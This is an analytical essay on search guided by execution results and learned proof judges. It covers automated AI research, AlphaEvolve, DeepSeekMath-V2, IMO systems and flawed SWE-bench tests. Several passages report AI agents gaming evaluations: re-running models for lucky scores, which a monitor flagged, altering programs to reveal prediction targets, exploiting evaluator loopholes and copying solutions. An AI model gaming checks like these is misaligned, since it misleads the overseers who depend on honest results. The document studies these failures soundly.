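In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a search of this kind on research into language models. Earlier studies had found that ideas written by language models often look convincing but fail when people carry them out, so Si and colleagues built a system that carries out each idea automatically.

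A model first describes an idea in ordinary language. A coding model then writes ten versions of the code change and gets up to two chances to correct any version that doesn't fit the existing program. The system takes the first version that fits, runs the modified program on available GPUs and returns the result.

The search had two tasks. The post-training task was to improve on GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a fixed time. The score was the model's highest accuracy on validation problems during training. The pre-training task was to shorten the time a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a target loss (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). To keep runs equally long, the search gave every idea 25 minutes and compared the losses reached. Si and colleagues measured the time to the target only for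 the best idea.

The first round consisted entirely of new ideas. In later rounds, the model wrote some variations that combined ideas which had beaten the baseline, and some new ideas meant to differ from all earlier ones. The split between the two began at half and half and shifted towards variations. Each round had 50 ideas for post-training and 80 for pre-training.

Within ten rounds, the best post-training accuracy rose from a baseline of 48.0 percent to 69.4 percent. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same task reached 68.8 percent. The 21-point gain over the baseline is far too large to be luck, but the 0.6-point lead over the student means little, since even on 1,000 problems an accuracy near 69 percent would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Pre-training time fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record, from a public competition, was 2.1 minutes.

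Si and colleagues also compared the search with best-of-n on the pre-training task, using OpenAI's GPT-5 for both. After 80 ideas the two were about level, as expected, because the first round of the search is itself a best-of-80. After 160 and 240 ideas, the search was clearly ahead. The comparison covers only one model, one task and three rounds, but it shows that later ideas benefited from earlier results.

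The table compares the average and best results across the whole search. The averages cover only ideas that needed new code, not those that adjusted existing settings.

| Model | Average accuracy, post-training | Best accuracy | Average loss, pre-training | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no search | 48.0% | – | 3.255 | – |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 60.0% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 69.4% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
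| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.5% | 61.6% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, the average idea was worse than making no change. This supports the assumption that unselected steps do harm in revision search, which was one way to defend the argument for a limit. But the search still made large gains, because measurements showed which ideas had made things worse, so the search could drop them.

### Stalls that better scores would not prevent

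Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds on both tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tended to level off early. Sonnet found that a simpler training rule worked better than GRPO in this setting, used it in every later round, and reached its best result by round two.

Noisy scores don't explain the stall well, since the three searches measured their results in the same way. The human record also shows that pre-training had plenty of room for improvement. The models more likely ran out of useful ideas or committed too early to one approach. Such a stall supports the optimist's conclusion for a different reason, and a stronger model may get past it.

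In a clearer example, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, to 67 mathematical problems. Fixed code runs each candidate program and scores the mathematical object the program produces. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved on it in several.

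One of the problems was to find small Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of q² points, a set is Nikodym if every point of the plane has a line through it whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result. The scoring had not changed, so the model's proposals must have limited the first search.

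Stronger models also make more progress with the same measurements. Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites the code and times it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't carry over to real training runs. The comparison between models is still fair, though, and better measurement doesn't explain the gain, since timing the code was no more reliable in 2026 than in 2025.

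Training a model on measured results can narrow its search. Si and colleagues used the same experiments as rewards in reinforcement learning for a 30-billion-parameter model. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea showed no clear upward trend. On the pre-training task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of its 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 at the end.

The reward may have been part of the cause, because it was zero for any idea whose code failed to run. Ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, so the training favoured simple ones. The reward thus reflected how easy an idea was to implement as well as how good it was. In a separate test, 84 percent of Sonnet's post-training ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42 percent did when GPT-5 wrote it. Execution feedback can therefore score a good idea too low if the coding model can't yet implement it.

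### Measuring how close a failure came

A run can also give a correct result that doesn't help guide the next step. If every draft fails a pass-or-fail test, they all get the same score, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. This is the case in the earlier example, where all sixteen continuations from each of two fragments fail.

Georgiev and colleagues met this difficulty in a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching cylinders can give two arrangements the same score even when the next cylinder is almost touching in one and far away in the other. A continuous score based on the distances distinguishes them, and using it made the search faster and more successful.

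Such a score is also a kind of prediction, because designers who reward small gaps assume that near misses tend to lead to solutions. The distances are exact, but an arrangement may have tiny gaps that no small movement can close. The assumption worked for the cylinders, and it puts some of the judgment that a PRM would supply into a formula written by people.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, describes the same need in other problems. One was Rota's Basis Conjecture, which is that any n bases, each a set of n independent vectors, can be written as the rows of a square grid, with each row ordered so that every column is also a basis. Complete solutions were rare, so Bérczi gave partial credit for each valid column. He found that without graded scores, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the evaluator. He ran about ten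 experiments per problem and revised the test cases and scoring between them, so a person was still judging whether the search was making progress.

Formal proofs provide another test, because a compiler can check them exactly. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained models to repair failed proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, using the compiler's error messages. At each step, their search either starts a new proof or repairs an earlier failure. One version chooses between these options at random, while the other uses a learned value function to estimate which is most promising. The table shows how many of 660 university competition problems a 32-billion-parameter model solved.

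| Method | 64 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, separate attempts | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Model trained on more complete proofs, separate attempts | 28 | 37 | 44 |
| Trained to repair, random choice | 63 | 80 | 104 |
| Trained to repair, value function | 63 | 82 | 110 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to repair proofs, and the value function added six solved problems at the largest budget. The search could work without good value estimates because the compiler rejected every wrong proof, so a poor choice of what to repair only wasted time. The number of problems solved by the search was also still rising quickly at 256 attempts, while the number solved by separate attempts had nearly levelled off.

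Repair also changes which proofs the model can reach. On most of the hard problems in a second benchmark, a statistical test showed that repaired proofs came from a different distribution than the model's direct attempts. This supports the earlier point that revision search can reach outputs that were very unlikely at the start.

Compiler messages are still a poor measure of how close a proof is to working. Repair fixed the most common error on those hard problems, an unfinished part of the proof, in only 0.34 percent of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that repair works best for local errors that recur in similar forms, and that deeper mistakes still limit it.

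### Longer projects in 2026

Two larger projects in 2026 had goals that were harder to measure completely than the speed of a program.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small language models. They studied ten kinds of behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared a leaderboard and could see one another's findings.

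The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the separate benchmarks, each expressed as a share of the possible improvement. A method that made no improvement on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, even if it improved on all the others. Some benchmarks graded answers by fixed rules and others used a language model, so the score was only partly independent of learned judges.

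The best score rose steadily for all ten behaviours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the best automated method closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, so this comparison partly measures the value of feedback. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

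The second project was a rewrite of Bun, a large set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could check the Rust version against the behaviour of the original. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because it let a system of agents automate much of the initial port. A high share of the tests passed after a few days.

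The project relied on human judgment as well as tests. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that before any code was written, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. For most of the following 11 days, he read the agents' output himself and had Claude change the process when he found problems. The goal was also unusually well defined, because a working version of the program already existed. A search for a new kind of program would have no existing version to compare against.

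### Scores that do not carry over

The highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points above the true value on average. Chen and colleagues chose the best of roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and say that the winning score is biased upwards for this reason.

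Some agents tried to exploit random variation in the scores. A monitor and a later review identified cheating in the records of 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a better score by chance. One such re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard. A leaderboard that keeps only the best score preserves lucky results, whereas averaging across runs should cancel noise that differs between them. Measuring the leading methods again would remove most of this error.

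Measuring again on the same examples won't reveal that a method just happens to suit them. A held-out benchmark, which the search never uses, can detect this. In the work by Chen and colleagues, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains carried over partly because the search had to satisfy several different tests at once. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

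The agents also had to preserve general abilities, but this safeguard was weaker because the evaluator rejected a method only if an ability had clearly declined. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so all ten passed. But if the methods had no real effect, all ten scores would fall by chance only about one time in a thousand. When checks are too imprecise, a search can make performance worse without the evaluator detecting it.

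Other results have carried over less well. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents worked on ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas work at larger scales or on other data.

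Even an exact score on every test case can mislead. Bérczi's *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a function that ranks singularities, the badly behaved points of a geometric shape. The rank should fall, perhaps after a delay, as a standard procedure repairs the shape. AlphaEvolve found a function that met this requirement on all 71 test cases, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a general conjecture based on it. He enlarged the test set to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and a new function passed all of them. Passing 100 cases is stronger evidence than passing 71, but it doesn't prove the general claim.

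In early runs, some ranking functions used information that revealed the number of steps taken. Such a rank can fall at every step without measuring the singularity. Georgiev and colleagues found similar exploits when they replaced a condition on a whole function with checks at separate points. For example, a search for a function that is never negative can pass the check with one that dips below zero between the points. In early work by Si and colleagues, models repeatedly changed the program so that the small model had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Scores kept improving in these searches as they moved towards solutions that exploited flaws in the checks.

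People also write bad tests by accident. SWE-bench gives a model real software and a bug report, then runs tests on the model's fix. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already reviewed. The blog Useful Machines reports that, of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve, 59.4 percent had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. Some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

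That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail tasks with broken tests. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, and there may be others outside it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30 percent of tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, were also broken. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

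A search guided by such tests would repeat their mistakes in every round. It would discard correct programs when a test is too strict, however often it runs them, and keep wrong ones when a test is too loose. Running a program removes the need to predict its test result, but someone still has to decide whether passing the test means that the work is good.

### Slow experiments and plans nobody can run

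Measured search also needs many runs. In the pre-training task, testing one idea used eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes, so 800 ideas needed up to about 2,700 GPU-hours. Testing ideas in parallel shortens each round, but the rounds must run one after another. Two hundred rounds would take three and a half days at 25 minutes each, and nearly 17 years at a month each.

Developers can save time by testing small or short versions of the real task, as Si et al. and Chen et al. did. The search then depends again on a prediction that what works in the smaller or shorter version will work in the full one. Chen et al. expect the problem to grow, because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and measuring them may take many long runs. They also point out that an agent has nothing to optimise if nobody has built a benchmark for a failure.

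Some results take time no matter how much computation is available. Anthropic gives the example of learning what a drug does over decades of use. Testing a plan to take control of a society could also alert people and change the conditions for the next attempt. A simulation would allow more attempts, but its predictions of how people respond would depend on a model that may be wrong.

Testing parts of the plan separately could make them much better than the policy's first drafts. But if a plan needs ten parts and each works 95 percent of the time, all ten work together only about 60 percent of the time, even if they don't affect one another. The separate tests also can't measure whether the parts affect one another.

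## Whether stronger models can judge unfinished work

No compiler or test suite can check a prose proof or a research proposal, so a search for either has to rely on a model's judgment. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported little success with PRMs and value models in large-scale training. In November 2025, the same month as Sutskever's interview, it published strong evidence that models can learn to judge at least one kind of work that can't be checked by running it.

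### Training a judge of proofs

Rewarding models for correct final answers brought them close to perfect scores in competitions with numerical answers. But a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof has no number to check. Models trained with these rewards often claimed that invalid proofs were correct, even when the flaws were obvious. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs.

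They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the solutions. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the predicted score and s is the mathematician's.

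A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the errors it lists don't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the listed errors are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so invented errors lowered the reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself.

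The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. This generator also had to grade its own proofs, and the accuracy of those grades made up 24 percent of the reward. If it writes a worthless proof, it can earn up to 0.24 by correctly grading the proof as 0, but it earns nothing if it grades the proof as perfect. Without such training, a generator tended to call its own proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

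As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to see, so the verifier needs new training labels. Shao and colleagues automated this labelling too. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the reported errors by majority vote. If it confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof gets their score. If it confirms no errors, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

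This partly answers the earlier objection that retraining a scorer requires reliable outcome scores from outside, because the new labels come from using more computation for checking. But if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

For the hardest problems, the final model both writes and checks proofs in a revision search:

1. Write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times.
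2. Take the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, and pair each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report errors.
3. Write one revised proof for each pair, up to 512 in all, and add them to the pool.
4. Repeat for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The search solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), earning 83.3 percent of the points. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

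Requiring 64 passes removes most of the random error that varies between checks. If a flawed proof had a 90 percent chance of passing each check independently, it would pass all 64 only about once in 850 attempts. Errors that the verifier repeats on every check are a greater danger, because a search this large has many chances to find a flawed proof that the verifier consistently accepts. In these competitions the search mostly found correct proofs, which is good evidence that a learned judge can guide a long search to correct results.

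### From competitions towards research

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which uses a similar loop. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier examines it and a reviser corrects it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. Feng and colleagues found that a separate verification step lets a model recognise flaws it overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of thought makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

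Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 96 percent on those 29. It also calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry that the mathematicians who posed the problem did not know how to determine in general. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in the resulting paper, though people wrote the final version.

Smaller models also benefit from such loops. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model called SU-01, using DeepSeekMath-V2 to provide the rewards for part of the training. SU-01 writes a proof, lists its faults, repairs them and repeats until the proof consistently passes its own checks. The loop raised its score from 21 to 35 points out of 42 at IMO 2025, and from 15 to 35 at the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where 35 was also the highest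 score among 340 human competitors. Experts graded the proofs from the loop, while an automatic grader scored the direct attempts, so part of the gain could come from the grading. But a gain of 14 to 20 points is probably too large for grading to explain all of it.

NVIDIA entered an open system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked its proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote 384 first drafts per problem. Two of the versions each judged every draft eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged perfect all 16 times. Otherwise it revised up to 16 of the best drafts, for at most eight rounds. The system scored 30 points, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

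Much of the success came from revision. In a separate test, Moshkov and colleagues took 51 problems for which the first round had produced no accepted proof. Further rounds produced accepted proofs for 44 of them, 18 in the second round and only two after the seventh.

They also compared rules for accepting a proof, using 300 drafts chosen to include many difficult, high-scoring ones. A jury of three models from other companies decided which drafts were correct.

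| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Two specialists, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two specialists, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two specialists, 16 of 16 (used at the IMO) | 1.1% | 81.3% |

A search can reject four in five correct proofs and still succeed if it produces enough of them. If the rejections were independent, ten correct proofs would give an 89 percent chance that at least one is accepted. A rejected proof also stays in the pool for revision, whereas accepting an incorrect proof soon ends the search for that problem.

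One accepted proof in this test was worthless because it relied on an invalid argument about rearranging columns, yet the three Nemotron versions gave it full marks in all 24 judgments. SU-01 failed an IMO 2025 problem through a similar invalid step. More judgments from the Nemotron versions would not have helped, because they shared a systematic error. The other companies' models caught the invalid argument, which suggests that a more varied panel would make fewer such mistakes.

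Even a varied panel made mistakes at the IMO. On the two problems the system failed to solve, both its own judges and the outside jury were too generous, by about two points in total. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based verification.

### A draft with gaps or an approach with promise

All these judges grade complete drafts. Even a draft with a gap is presented as a proof of the whole statement, so the judge only has to determine whether it is one. A value estimate instead predicts whether an unfinished approach will eventually work. The correctness of the work so far doesn't settle this, because three correctly proved lemmas may not help prove the full statement, while a draft with a fatal mistake may need only one new idea to become correct.

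The pessimist can reply that the distinction no longer matters much. These are revision searches, so they never have to score a fragment, and each critique gives the next round something specific to repair. On this view, the first premise of the case for a limit is false for these searches, and the problems with PRM-guided search have little bearing on what they can achieve.

On the optimist's reading, the same results do not test the limit. Olympiad solutions are short enough that a model can attempt a full solution hundreds of times, and whether a proof is correct depends only on what is on the page. A ten-year plan takes too long to attempt that many times, and although a judge can find contradictions in it, a plan without any may still fail because of how other people respond.

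Both readings leave out some of the judging that these systems already do. SU-01's first drafts for the 2026 USA olympiad had a median length of 106,000 tokens, including its reasoning. A model can use that much reasoning productively only if it drops some unpromising ideas and pursues better ones before it has a complete proof. Nobody has separately measured how well SU-01 makes those choices, but its results would be hard to explain if it made them at random.

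The searches also use scores for complete drafts as rough value estimates when choosing which drafts to revise. A draft that scores 0.5 is revised on the assumption that it is closer to a correct proof than one that scores 0. Moshkov and colleagues came close to testing this assumption when they tried to save computation by judging each first draft three times instead of 64 and keeping only the best 32.

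To see what the cheaper method would lose, they took problems that the full system had solved by revision and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The cheaper method would have discarded that draft in 44 percent of the problems. Human experts graded the 14 accepted proofs that came from these drafts and found 13 fully correct. The other fell short because the problem statement was missing assumptions.

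Three judgments per draft still worked better than random selection. If each pool contained 128 drafts, the usual number in the single-model experiments, keeping 32 at random would have discarded the crucial draft 75 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent using the judgments. Losing that draft didn't necessarily mean failure, because another surviving draft might have led to a correct proof, but the result does show that three judgments of a draft's current quality are a poor guide to its promise. How well 64 judgments work remains unclear, since the drafts in question had already survived selection by the full system.

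### How well models find mistakes

Tests of whether stronger models are better verifiers can mislead, because some of the human labels are wrong and because patterns unrelated to mathematics can predict the labels. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and its problem doesn't mention a triangle. The rule was right 65 percent of the time on one widely used test, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with hyphens.

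Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on human labels. On proofs from recent competitions, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23 to 54 percent. They then tested the judge on solutions to problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions were correct, so a judge accepting at random would score 50 percent. The share of accepted solutions that were correct rose only from 60 to 63 percent, which is within the noise. They suspect the judge had mainly learned to recognise poor proof style, such as missing justifications, rather than false mathematics.

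A version of this judge reached 98 percent when it had a marking scheme in both training and testing, but a search for something new has no marking scheme to give its judge.

Stronger models look considerably better at judging proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models catch more wrong proofs than weak models do, while accepting about the same share of correct ones. Huang and colleagues therefore reject a proof as soon as any of several checks finds an error. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of wrong proofs caught from about 66 to 82 percent, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92 to 85 percent.

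They then examined proofs that human annotators had marked as correct but the models had rejected, to see whether the reported errors were real.

| Model | Serious error that annotators missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Nearly all of the smallest model's objections were unfounded, while most of the larger models' objections were valid. This is the clearest evidence here that judgment improves with general ability. It also means such benchmarks underrate the best judges, because the benchmark labels count some correct rejections as mistakes.

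*Hard2Verify* (Pandit et al., 2025) tests whether models can judge the individual steps of a solution. It uses very recent olympiad problems and solutions by the strongest models of the time, so that judges would face subtle errors. A step counts as incorrect if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier one. This rule is sensible for marking a competition, but the resulting labels differ from value in the same way as the human step labels described earlier. A high score would show that a model can tell whether the work so far is right. A search needs that judgment, but it isn't enough for choosing between approaches.

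### Predicting success partway through a task

Work on agents comes closer to measuring value estimates directly. An agent acts in many steps, such as searching a website or running commands, and an observer can estimate at any step how likely the attempt is to succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give this probability with every action. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is 1 − (c − Y)². The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success.

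Hathidara measures the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher score than a step from a failed one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Training on recorded attempts in three simulated environments raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

Most of this may be of little use to a search. A predictor given only the step count and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, beating the trained agent in two of the three environments. The agent still scored between 0.63 and 0.81 after the effects of those two factors were removed, so it had learned something beyond them.

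The agent could also score well by recognising easy tasks. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, and the agent predicts each attempt's chance of success using only its task's success rate. Its AUROC would be 0.90, although it couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A search has to choose among attempts at a single task, so recognising easy tasks wouldn't help.

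Hathidara therefore compared attempts at the same task separately. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at predicting which attempts at a given task would succeed. There was some early signal of this in one environment, a set of text-based games. This supports the optimist on the point that matters most for search, though only for a small model.

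*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) represents each attempt at a task as a path through a space of actions and observations, and reports that successful and failed attempts at the same task separate in that space. Simple classifiers trained on one task at a time predicted the outcomes of new attempts at that task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A more general model, Precog-RM, also works on unfamiliar tasks and agents, and makes confident predictions long before an attempt ends. Using it to stop attempts early during reinforcement learning cut computation by up to 47 percent, with little change in the trained agent's performance.

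The best of these figures comes from classifiers that were given examples of both success and failure at the same task. A search for something that nobody has achieved can supply only failures. Precog-RM is more relevant because it needs only a few examples. However, its success on new tasks in familiar kinds of environment doesn't show that it could detect progress towards an unprecedented goal.

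A model's internal activity may also contain more information about its chances of success than its stated confidence does. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal activity of models with up to 14 billion parameters to predict whether agents would eventually succeed on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. These predictions were consistently better than ones based on the generated text and its probabilities. Inaccurate stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information a search needs.

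### Ideas that fail when someone tries them

Research is a harder test of judgment, because an idea can be clear, original and free of errors, and still not work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas about language models, some written by experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Once reviewers could see the results, ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas, which had been rated lower, were now rated higher.

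The misleading early ratings came from human experts, which suggests that even a specialist can learn rather little about how a proposal will turn out by reading it. The ratings aren't evidence that models judge worse than people do. The model that wrote the ideas is also several generations old. A search that kept the best-rated proposals would have selected partly for features that impress reviewers, and correcting this by running the experiments would have taken 100 hours per idea.

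More recent agents can run experiments themselves, but their judgment remains in doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work intended for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the view that agents have improved faster at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing.

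OpenAI's figures also suggest that people still supply part of this judgment. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish between warning an agent that its approach was failing and supplying a missing password, so it only roughly indicates how often the agents misjudged their progress.

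### Accuracy against difficulty

Aletheia provides the best comparison across levels of difficulty. Its answers to olympiad-style problems scored 96 percent. On exercises for doctoral students, it answered fewer than 60 percent of the problems, and just over 82 percent of its answers were correct. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The verifier accepted 212 answers. Of the 200 that people could clearly grade, 68.5 percent were fundamentally flawed and 31.5 percent were technically correct.

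This pattern can appear even if the judge is just as accurate on harder problems, because fewer of the answers it sees are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If 90 percent of the answers it sees are correct, then 98 percent of those it accepts are correct. That share falls to 82 percent if half the answers are correct, and to 33 percent if a tenth are. Aletheia's results are close to these figures. They give no clear sign that its verifier became less accurate across the three levels, though they don't prove that its accuracy stayed the same.

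Even if a judge's error rate stays constant, the answers it accepts become less reliable as a search pursues more ambitious goals, because good answers become rarer. In the test, the rule that NVIDIA used at the IMO accepted 1.1 percent of wrong proofs and 18.7 percent of correct ones. At those rates, about 65 percent of accepted drafts are correct if one draft in ten is correct, but fewer than 2 percent are if only one in a thousand is. The true figures would probably be better, since the wrong proofs in that test were unusually convincing. But to keep its results equally trustworthy, a judge must reduce its false acceptance rate about as fast as correct drafts become rare.

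As long as the critiques are mostly right, each round of revision raises the share of correct drafts, so the judge doesn't have to pick one success from a thousand first attempts. A stronger model also makes judging easier, because it writes more correct drafts and catches more errors. These effects have clearly been enough for olympiad problems. On open research problems in late 2025, they were not yet enough to make an accepted answer more likely right than wrong, though newer models may have changed that.

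Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. This was partly because Aletheia had not received the database's conventions for technical terms. Even a perfect proof checker would have approved these 50 answers, since their proofs were valid. Only 13 answers, or 6.5 percent of the 200, correctly addressed the intended question, and several of those repeated existing solutions. Less precise goals, such as a good business strategy, leave far more room for a search to solve the wrong problem.

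## Whether a faulty evaluator stops a search or misdirects it

A search can move far from the policy without getting better, so it doesn't follow from unreliable scores that the search stays near the policy. The case for a limit relies on that inference. How far the search moves depends on the kind of error in the scores. Fresh noise differs each time the scorer sees the same work, while a fixed error stays the same, as when a reward model always overrates long answers.

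### Two limiting cases

A search might draw eight candidates for the next step from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. If each score is a fresh random number, unrelated to the candidate's content, every candidate is equally likely to be kept, so the one kept is a random draw from the policy. This holds in every round, so the finished answers have exactly the policy's distribution, and their KL divergence from it is zero however many rounds the search runs.

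If the scorer follows a fixed rule unrelated to quality, the search favours the same texts every time. For example, the scorer might hash each text, turning it into an arbitrary-looking number, and prefer higher numbers. The KL bound is the same for any ranking, so each choice among eight can still move the output by up to 1.20 nats, and eight choices by up to 9.6. These limits are the same as with a perfect scorer, but the expected true gain is zero.

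Real scores lie between these cases. The table applies the earlier simple model to eight rounds of eight candidates each. The candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between score and true gain. The distances assume that no two candidates are the same.

| What the score contains | Distance from the policy | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| True gain only | 9.6 nats | 11.4 |
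| Fresh noise only | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed rule unrelated to quality | 9.6 nats | 0 |
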